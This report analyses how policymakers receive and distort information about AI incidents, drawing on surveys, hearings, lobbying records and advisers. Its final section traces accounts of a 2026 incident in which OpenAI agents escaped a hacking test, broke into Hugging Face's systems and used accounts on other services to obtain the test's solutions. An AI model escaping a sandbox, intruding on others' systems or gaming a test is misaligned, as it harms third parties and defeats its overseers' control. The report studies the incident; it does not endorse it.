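The most recent survey is more closely related to AI incidents. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI.

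Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. People whose estimates differ this much can interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree. If an incident report has a likelihood ratio of 4 for that claim, an official who starts at 15% should move to 41%, and one who starts at 75% should move to 92%.

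Respondents also judged whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene, and restore safe behaviour. About 48% said it "depends entirely on implementation", and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. The first answer is sensible, but it shows little about what these officials would assume when they heard about a particular incident.

The survey team overstated some of the results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so at least half of them thought this was more likely not to happen. The remark may have been a slip in a live discussion, but the think tank then printed it in its newsletter.

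The written report has a subtler error. It says most respondents believe the risk of catastrophe already exceeds the level they would accept, based on the finding that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above that level. Someone who estimates the risk at 5% and would accept 5% is counted in the 61% but doesn't think the risk is too high.

The survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents were answering amid "some of the most serious AI incidents to date", and they go straight from the results to the breaches of July and August, so a hurried reader could conclude that the officials were reacting to those breaches. In the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says that the recent loss-of-control incidents all happened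 after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results.

The survey is therefore useful mainly as a baseline. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by September, members of Congress were voicing alarm after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity.

### Whom policymakers say they rely on

In the survey for *How new issues become polarized*, state legislators also ranked seven groups by how important they were "to listen to" on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and, to a lesser extent, to academics and the federal government. The parties agreed more on specific questions. Both ranked academics and think tanks second on average for ethical and social issues, and third for security and economic competitiveness.

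If those preferences still hold, a Republican may give more weight than a Democrat to a developer's own account of an incident, while both might accept an academic's account. However, the legislators were saying who should be heard, and the people who actually reach them may be different, since a company with ten lobbyists can reach even an office that thinks companies matter least.

Some national security officials see this dependence as a problem. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey worried that the government relies so heavily on the AI industry's expertise that regulators could end up serving the industry. The site also highlights the finding that the government cannot verify claims by the leading AI companies.

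Policymakers increasingly consult AI itself. In a Penta Group survey covered in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% of respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. According to Axios, this puts AI on a par with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% against 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% against 23%).

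How Penta drew its sample matters more than the sample's size. Axios describes the 2,060 respondents as federal policymakers and senior staff, but Penta Group's own description adds "key opinion formers", who may not hold public office. Neither article says how many of these there were or how Penta recruited respondents. Congress has only 535 voting members, so most of the respondents cannot have been voting members of Congress.

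Chance is very unlikely to produce a rise of 10 percentage points between two random samples of this size. But if Penta reached more junior staff in 2026 than in 2025, the rise could partly reflect their habits. An increase is easy to believe, given how quickly AI use has spread elsewhere. The exact figure of 27% is less certain, and "informs" could mean anything from checking a date to adopting an argument.

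### Chatbots as intermediaries

A chatbot that answers an aide's questions about an incident is another intermediary. Its answers depend on how the aide phrases the questions, so it has no fixed message that others can read and criticise, as a columnist or lobbyist does.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which carries Washington Post reporting, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert, though he accepts that it may not be completely correct. A Republican aide said a subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write the questions. House guidance bars staff from finalising legislation with a chatbot or giving it constituents' data, but most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules.

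Staff may also pass on an AI's answer without reading it closely. One office submitted an amendment summary that still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Most copied text has no such marks, so a colleague would take it for the aide's own work.

The Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, has tested how well AI summarises bills. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), its director told a House committee in June 2026 that the service had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that fewer than 3% of the results met its standards.

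The 97% of summaries that failed did not necessarily contain factual errors, because the standards covered coherence, relevance and objectivity as well as accuracy. Some of the models were presumably up to two years old, and the figure comes without a pass rate for first drafts by human analysts. The director was also asking for $1.6 million a year for AI staff and a more specialised model, so a poor result for the existing tools supported the request. Even so, 3% is very low when the model is given the complete text. An aide who asks a chatbot about an AI incident usually has no equivalent of the bill to give it or to check the answer against.

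Representative Julie Johnson responded that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security of the accuracy of AI". Her advice is good, but she treats a result on four standards as a result about accuracy. FedScoop also reports that a member asked an AI during the hearing whether AI should replace the research service, and it answered "probably not".

Using chatbots to learn about AI incidents creates an unusual conflict of interest. The House has approved ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both had agents involved in the 2026 break-ins. An aide who asks ChatGPT about the Hugging Face breach is relying on OpenAI's product for an account of OpenAI's conduct. Researchers could check whether models are biased towards their makers by putting the same questions to several companies' models. Even without such bias, many offices may get the same mistake from the same model,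 which would make their accounts shared-source reports.

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker found substantial AI assistance in congressional speeches but no effect on members' policy positions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a chatbot could still give a member a wrong idea of what happened in an incident without changing how the member votes.

### Which expert a policymaker happens to meet

Policymakers who prefer to ask a human expert may get very different answers depending on the expert's field. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) replied. The respondents rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

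Experts who knew the least about safety concepts tended to be the least worried. One of the concepts was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. Familiarity with one key concept had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, knew the concepts well and were much more worried than everyone else, so they may have produced much of the correlation. People who already worry about AI also have more reason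 to read about its dangers. When Field had respondents read a short passage about the risks, their views did not clearly change, though reading a short passage is not equivalent to years of study.

The abstract also understates the experts' familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aim. It says that only 21% had heard of the concept, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and at least 37% had heard of it.

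For a senator, the differences between professions may matter more than the correlation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 in response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. A senator who knows an engineer will probably hear a calmer view of an incident than one who knows a safety researcher. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard machine learning methods, so neither expert is simply better informed. The senator could ask each expert what they have worked on and whether they have studied similar incidents.

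### Coding what members of Congress say

Members of Congress seldom answer surveys, so several people have tried to infer their beliefs from public statements. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (2026) spent a few hundred dollars doing this with two language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's statements about AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), how much they worried about human extinction and how much they focused on competition with China.

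About 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, with no obvious split by party. The search found no substantial quotes for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roe checked some of the quotes and scores by hand and found few errors, but describes the scores as noisy.

A successor, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), came out in November. Claude again did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked almost all the senators' grades but fewer of the House members'. By this count, 42 senators and 120 House members have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. The total isn't comparable with Roe's 20 in January, so it doesn't show that concern rose eightfold. Roe's count included members whose only worry was losing a race to China, while Amram graded statements about catastrophe, used a different scale and counted senators in the next Congress.

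Using better models to code the statements more accurately would not make them better evidence of belief, as a journalist's experiment shows. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist sorted 256 members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed" by their public record, then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. Communications staff responded with anxious calls and messages, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed".

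One of them, Representative Dave Min, had said at a roundtable that without proper thought about AI's challenges "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". The statement Min sent in reply praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and mentioned safety and jobs as challenges. Min may well believe both statements, but his category changed because he was addressing a different audience. A model that found only one of the statements would have confidently given a different score. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive.

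Staff also often write public statements, and chatbots now do some of that writing, so a language model used to code a speech may be analyzing text that another model produced. Votes offer a partial check. A commenter on Roe's post who had recently started working in politics warned that a member can sincerely express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it, because each bill has some flaw that gives the member a reason to oppose it.

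Members' statements are better evidence of what they want particular audiences to hear than of what they believe. They are still useful to someone preparing an incident briefing because they suggest which positions a member would find hard to abandon.

### The missing survey

A limited search found no survey that compared policymakers' beliefs about what happened in a named AI incident with the record. It also found no survey of policymakers that began after July 2026. The search did not cover other countries, so such surveys may exist there.

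The July 2026 breach would be a good survey subject because some of its facts are easy to check. Researchers could ask legislative aides which company announced it first, whose models were responsible and whether those models were being tested at the time. They could also include an invented detail to see how many aides accept it. If each aide also said how sure they were and where they had learned it, the researchers could compare those who had read the company's statement with those who relied on the news, a lobbyist or a chatbot.

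Because companies revise their accounts, the researchers would have to score each answer against what was publicly known on the day the aide gave it. They would also need a response rate much higher than 2%, since the offices that know least about an incident are probably the least likely to reply.

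## Hearings, briefings and letters as records of who informs lawmakers

Hearing transcripts, travel filings and lobbying reports show who actually reached policymakers, not just whom policymakers say in surveys that they listen to. Each kind of record omits a good deal. In the United States, congressional committee hearings provide the fullest record because witnesses testify in public and under their own names.

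### How Congress puts a hearing together

Ban, Park and You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, describe how committees choose witnesses. Staff look for candidates and members suggest names, but the chair decides whom the majority invites. Since 1970, the rules have also let the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Committees sometimes want a range of views and sometimes only one, so a witness list mainly shows whom a few politicians wanted others to hear. Those politicians may already have learned what they needed in private.

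Witnesses normally file a written statement before the hearing and then summarise it aloud in about five minutes. The written statement is the better source for tracing an account of an AI incident, since a witness short of time may well skip the caveats.

House rules also require witnesses from outside government to attach a CV and a disclosure form. On the form, they must list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also list any role in running an organisation with an interest in that subject. They don't have to list private donors, so a researcher whose institute depends on gifts from an AI company, or from a foundation concerned about AI's risks, can fill in the form truthfully without naming the donor.

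Witness lists can be even less informative. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the web page for a hearing that September, lists witnesses by title without naming their employers. It describes Adam Thierer, who works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, only as a "Senior Technology & Innovation Fellow."

Members can add letters to the record too. At the same hearing, one Democrat submitted a letter from California's privacy regulator and another submitted one from the Council for Innovation Promotion. Lawmakers also send letters to companies, as they did to OpenAI after the July 2026 breach. These letters are dated and usually set out what the senders think happened, so a researcher can compare them with what was public that day.

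### Meetings that leave no transcript

Lobbying reports list the client, the issues and the money spent, but not what anyone said. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, argues that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap left by Congress's lack of technical staff. This is plausible, but the article gives no count of such briefings.

Staff trips are better documented. In March 2026, the House Committee on Ethics (2026) approved a policy assistant's trip to a three-day seminar on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The university and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation sponsored the trip. The assistant had to file a disclosure within 15 days of returning and attach the sponsor's form. These documents show who paid, who organised the seminar and what was on the programme, but not what the professors told staff about the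 risks of AI. The programme included a tour of MIT's fusion research centre, so the university may also have hoped to interest staff in its other work.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, reproduces a reporter's account of a private meeting with industry panellists. Representative Eric Burlison called a company's automated factories "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen" and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Representative Maxwell Frost worried that Congress would fail to act and that in ten years "the house is on fire". Colleagues who asked the two about the meeting afterwards would probably have heard very different accounts.

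### Who testifies and what they bring

Ban and colleagues collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up 25% of witnesses, businesses and their trade associations 17%, think tanks and universities 8%, and private citizens only 3%. The number of witnesses peaked in the late 1970s and has since fallen to about a fifth of that level, so an invitation is now much harder to get.

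They also estimated how much analytical information witnesses provided by counting words associated with reasoning and information-seeking in House transcripts. Officials and researchers used the most of these words, while private citizens and religious groups used the fewest. The difference between officials and citizens was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The method also measures vocabulary rather than accuracy, so an executive could score high while leaving out a crucial caveat.

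House committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies to hearings on policy with no bill attached, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings on a bill. Ban and colleagues think committees use hearings without a bill to learn about a subject, and later hearings to judge a bill's political prospects. If AI follows the same pattern, evaluators have the best chance of explaining an incident before anyone has written a bill about it.

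The mix of witnesses also shifted when the president's party did not control the House: officials' share fell by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rose by about two. In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban and colleagues argue that party leaders and interest groups use the choice of witnesses to control what legislators learn.

Congress's own experts may affect which outsiders it hears from. After Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the share of research witnesses fell by at least 24% in the two House committees that had used the office most. The office's staff had probably helped those committees find good researchers to invite, but this evidence comes from only two committees, and something else could explain the drop.

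#### Witnesses at AI hearings

The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to *Policy and Governance*, a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In 2025, 37% of witnesses came from industry, the largest group, and 15% came from academia. Industry's share was about twice the 17% that businesses had in Ban and colleagues' data, though the two teams may have defined their categories differently.

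Stanford HAI also writes that industry's share of witnesses rose "from 13% to 37%". The 13% cannot be the share in 2017, because there were only five witnesses that year and one of them would already be 20%. It presumably comes from a later year, so an aide who paired it with the 2017 witness count would report the wrong industry share for 2017.

Witness counts also miss written submissions. At one hearing of the U.S. Senate (2025), the only witness was Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, so a count would put industry's share of witnesses at zero. But the printed record includes letters from two industry groups, the Partnership for AI Infrastructure and the Software & Information Industry Association.

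### Whether senators keep the caveats

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the content of six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that industry witnesses spread three ideas that senators then adopted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it.

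Leach's most relevant claim for a study of distortion is that senators often drop the qualifications in industry testimony. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", which looks like a dropped qualification. But in Leach's other example, Senator Dick Durbin kept the qualification. He spoke of AI's "potential" and said that drug companies "could" use it.

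The evidence that senators took these ideas from industry is even weaker, because in two of Leach's examples the senator spoke before the industry representative. Leach quotes an executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor", but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Leach also writes that senators took up the link between AI and American values after industry representatives had made it, but the senator quoted as an example spoke at the first hearing, and the company founder who warned against the "Chinese model" spoke at the fifth. The senators might have heard these ideas from industry in private, or both groups might have picked them up from the same newspapers.

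Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the number at ten of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Sorting them by their main employer in that list gives a more mixed picture:

| Employer | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | 9 |
| Universities and research institutes | 6 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
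| State government | 1 |
| Policy initiative | 1 |
| None listed (a former OpenAI employee) | 1 |

Including everyone Leach labels as having past or partial industry ties raises the total to 13 of 21, or 62%. But that total includes William Saunders and Helen Toner, who had both left OpenAI and were arguing for more outside oversight. Counting them as industry representatives would misrepresent what senators heard about the industry.

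Leach chose quotations to illustrate themes and did not count how often senators kept or dropped a caveat. Researchers could count this by listing every qualified claim in the written statements and checking what senators later said about it, much as Sumner and colleagues compared press releases with papers. The researchers would also need hearings about specific incidents, since Leach's examples concern AI's benefits.

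### Two parties and two sets of studies

Even legislators who want to consult the original research may not all look at the same studies. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), matched scientific papers to 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science under Democratic control as under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks' documents were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning think tanks.

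Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, partly because many papers were cited only once and so could not have been cited by both. Furnas and colleagues therefore estimated that the overlap would be 12% to 13% if party made no difference. Among papers with at least two citations from congressional committees, the actual overlap was 31% and the expected overlap was 59%. By either measure, the two sides shared about half as many papers as they would have by chance.

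Differences in subject matter do not fully explain this, since overlap was also low between documents with nearly identical titles. For example, two think tanks writing about the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. The left-leaning one cited research on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs. After an AI incident, one think tank could similarly cite tests in which agents misbehaved while another cited studies of what regulation costs. Both could be accurate and still leave their readers with very different ideas of what the problem was.

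Hearing documents include witnesses' statements, and the study classifies each document by the party that controls the committee. It therefore counts a paper cited by the minority's witness as cited by the majority party, which probably makes the parties look more alike than they are. A citation also doesn't show that any legislator read the paper.

*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examines the shared papers more closely. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*, an article from their university, reports an overlap of 6.7%. Both studies draw on the same two databases, so the second figure does not independently confirm the first. The article's headline fits poorly with the finding that 93% of the papers had been cited by only one side.

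### How aides judge what constituents want

Most outside information passes through a legislator's senior aides. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016, with a response rate of 9.6%. The aides estimated what share of their legislator's constituents supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared these answers with estimates from large opinion polls.

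The aides did badly. For instance, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides with more years in Congress did no better, and neither did those whose bosses faced close elections. Their own opinions seem to have influenced their guesses, because aides who favoured a policy estimated its support 17 to 36 percentage points higher than aides who opposed it.

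Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors about public opinion than those who relied on unions and other mass-membership groups. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that contact with business groups skews aides' picture of the public. But all of the mass-membership groups in the survey were liberal, and the public leaned towards the liberal position on most of the five policies. An aide who believed whatever liberal groups said would have looked well informed in this survey, but might have looked badly informed on an issue where the public leaned the other way.

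The researchers also used a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without saying so directly. Half of the aides saw a list of four kinds of people and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The average answer was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45% of aides had gotten a new perspective from such a group. With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly all aides.

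The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that about 45% of aides "report having changed their opinion about legislation" after a contribution. Aides can gain a new perspective without changing their opinion, and the survey question did not cover whether the money made any difference. If the figure is right, it mostly shows that donors get to talk to aides and sometimes tell them something new.

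In another experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill from ordinary constituents, a citizens' association or a large company's employees. They considered the employees' letters more representative of constituents than the letters from ordinary constituents. In interviews, aides said that offices log every letter, call and email and use the totals when advising lawmakers how to vote. After an AI incident, a developer with many employees in a district could therefore affect an aide's idea of local opinion without disputing any facts.

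### Who informs Congress about AI

Technology companies have by far the most AI lobbyists. *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against corporate influence, counts 1,448 people who lobbied on AI for software and services companies in 2025, or 30% of all AI lobbyists. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying that year, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined. These sums cover lobbying on all issues, and Meta and Google lobby on many besides AI.

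Lawmakers also hear from critics of the industry. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) describes her testimony that June on the risks the AI industry poses to the economy. The table lists the main groups, with one piece of evidence on each group's access and an assessment of its interests.

| Intermediary | Evidence of access | Interest in the outcome |
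|---|---|---|
| AI developers | About 38 of 102 witnesses at AI hearings in 2025 came from industry, by Stanford HAI's figures | Rules they can live with, and a reputation for safety |
| Industry bodies | Two had letters printed in the record of a 2025 U.S. Senate hearing | A position all members can accept, which may hide their disagreements |
| Evaluators | None of the 21 witnesses in Leach's six hearings worked mainly on testing other companies' models for danger | More demand for testing, but also continued access to developers' models |
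| Advocacy groups | The AI Now Institute testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 | The laws they campaign for, and donors who share their concerns |
| Universities | MIT hosted congressional staff for three days, as filings with the House Committee on Ethics show | Research funding from government and companies |
| Placed fellows | They work inside members' offices | Their next job, and good relations with whoever pays for the fellowship |
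| Congressional research bodies | Committees and members ask them for advice | Budgets that depend on the members they advise |

None of these groups is neutral, so a legislator may do better to combine sources whose interests conflict, for example by asking a developer and an advocacy group which facts about an incident they both accept.

#### Advisers on the public payroll

Congress has rebuilt some of its own expertise. The Government Accountability Office, its auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the site that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent office, which released a study of generative AI within about six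 months of ChatGPT's launch.

Britain went further and put evaluators inside the government. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and the government has exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for staff. A British minister can therefore ask about an incident and get an answer from people who have tested similar models and don't sell them. But the institute needs developers' cooperation, and its staff work for a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

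British parliamentary committees are also easier to give evidence to than American ones. They usually publish an open call for written evidence, so an engineer who knows about an incident can send in an account without a chair's invitation.

### Fellows in congressional offices

Several programmes place people with technical training in Congress, usually for about a year and at no cost to the office. The best known for AI are the Horizon Fellowship, TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, instead trains staff who already work in government. Its AI policy director, Samuel Hammond, told Transformer that aides come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction.

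*What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) is a first-hand account of advising a senator on AI. Wagstaff spent two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working on machine learning for space exploration, and then advised Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024 as one of six AAAS fellows in a special AI group. Wagstaff analysed AI bills, met companies, constituents and federal agencies, and taught the office's staff to use AI, while also covering space and aviation.

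Wagstaff also drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, which the senator then ranked. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, a bill for a national campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do. Kelly and a Republican colleague introduced it in July 2024.

The argument for fellows is that Congress badly needs people with technical expertise and has trouble hiring them. Wagstaff reports that the AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. When a developer sends a technical account of an incident, a fellow can notice a missing error rate or ask which logs the company kept. Without a fellow, many offices would probably ask a lobbyist.

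Critics worry more about who pays for the advice than about its quality. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund the AAAS's special AI group. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding Horizon's fellows. The critics fear that the companies' money could steer Congress away from strict rules, and that the foundation's could shift its attention from present harms to distant dangers.

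Either funder can influence policy without instructing its fellows, by selecting people who already share its outlook and will advise honestly. Wagstaff's list shows how, because a senator who ranks ten ideas won't consider an eleventh that the fellow left out. The resulting bill gives little support to either side's suspicions. It doesn't obviously favour AI companies, though they would presumably prefer consumer education about AI to regulation of their products. Nobody knows what Kelly's office would have proposed without a fellow.

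Kosar considers privately funded fellowships good on the whole, but asks why Congress relies on the technology industry for people it could hire itself. Hiring them directly would remove the need for outside funders, though congressional offices would have to compete with industry salaries. Until then, an office can at least find out who funds its fellow and get a second opinion when an incident involves that funder.

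### How advocates choose an incident

Advocates cannot brief legislators on every incident, and some test which ones persuade people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which liberals and conservatives listened to scripts about the dangers of AI and turned a dial to show how much they agreed.

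In the first round, the script quoted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support its warnings about catastrophe. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Between the rounds, more details of the Hugging Face breach came out, and Engagious, a research firm that tests messages, replaced the quotations with a simple account of the breach. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified.

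The result fits the idea that a real event makes a future danger easier to imagine, but the test cannot show how much the incident itself contributed, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The report gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part or who paid. It also dismisses the arguments in the opposing script as weak without saying whether as much work went into improving that script.

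Engagious's reason for choosing the incident matters more here than the size of the effect. The firm recommends the breach because it makes catastrophe seem plausible, and places it between current problems such as job losses and future ones such as AI threatening humanity. That is a reasonable way to choose an example for a speech, but a legislator can't learn from the example how often agents break out. An advocate with a hundred incidents to choose from would pick the same one whether the other ninety-nine were similar or trivial. Companies have the opposite incentive and may prefer to talk about incidents in which their safeguards worked.

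In the first round, the participants had also supported all six proposed policies, including a requirement that AI companies report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who want only that requirement may therefore not need to use their most frightening example.

The same script can later reach Congress in letters from constituents. If an advocacy group uses it in a campaign and 200 people write to their senator about the breach, the office will log 200 letters. These would be good evidence that 200 constituents care about the issue, but they would provide only one account of what happened in the breach.

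## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, from disclosure to Senate hearing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a good case for studying how secondhand accounts distort events, because most people who relayed it did so in dated documents, often with footnotes, and OpenAI later published enough to check the early accounts.

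### The first accounts

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face blamed an autonomous "AI-agent system" in the notice and said it took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had powered the system. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that the company described only as "pre-release". OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. It wrote that the test, ExploitGym, ran in a "highly isolated environment" where agents could use the network only to install software. It also wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

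OpenAI called these findings preliminary, and its staff had connected their agents to the break-in only the day before. But the company also wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on finding a solution, which could easily have left readers too sure of the motive.

OpenAI wrote in its account of Hugging Face's notice that Hugging Face had contained "an AI agent". If Axios summarised the notice accurately, Hugging Face had described a system that could include any number of agents, and OpenAI changed this to a single agent. The singular was later used in Congress.

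Headlines similarly changed the number of models. The Axios headline attributes the incident to "one of its models", while the article lists two. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a CNBC headline in which the models broke out of a "training environment", though OpenAI had described a test. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also got online during training, but CNBC's headline was still wrong when it appeared.

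OpenAI's statement about the incident also promoted its models. It called the break-in "unprecedented", credited the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI had reasons to make both its models and its precautions look good. Describing the test as "highly isolated" made the precautions sound careful and the escape more impressive. OpenAI therefore had reasons to emphasise the incident as well as to minimise it, which the simple cheap talk model doesn't capture because it assumes the sender's bias runs in one direction.

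*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, more carefully calls the incident the first "publicly disclosed and verified" case of its kind, which allows for earlier cases that companies did not disclose.

Journalists and other AI companies soon wanted more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions at a media event, saying the investigation was continuing. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

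On 28 July, OpenAI added that the "pre-release" model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In a further update on 29 July, it announced that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour.

OpenAI must have known on 21 July which models it planned to release, so the correction about the prototype isn't a revision. The company may use "pre-release" for any model that isn't out yet, but outsiders would have taken it to mean that the model was coming soon.

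### How Congress retold it

Lawmakers started talking about the incident within days. At a hearing the following week, Senator Maria Cantwell said that "one of its advanced models broke out of the sandbox", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Representative Ted Lieu wrote on X about "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue". Lieu and a Republican colleague were proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models. Both lawmakers described a single model, as the headlines had, although several were involved. The difference matters a little for Lieu's bill, because it is easier to imagine switching off one model than several.

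Some policymakers also heard about the incident privately. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news story that Rep. Lieu's office posted on his website, reports that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure. According to a photo caption in Branch (2026), *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Senator Raphael Warnock on 29 July. Neither source reports what was said in the briefing or the meeting.

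On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, follows OpenAI's wording closely. It refers to several models and keeps a hedge, saying that OpenAI "seemingly" failed to notice the activity in real time. But it describes one of the models as "pre-release", even though it cites the version of OpenAI's statement that had corrected this description three days earlier. Branch's article, published the day before the letter, had already called that model an internal prototype.

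#### The letter from 29 House members

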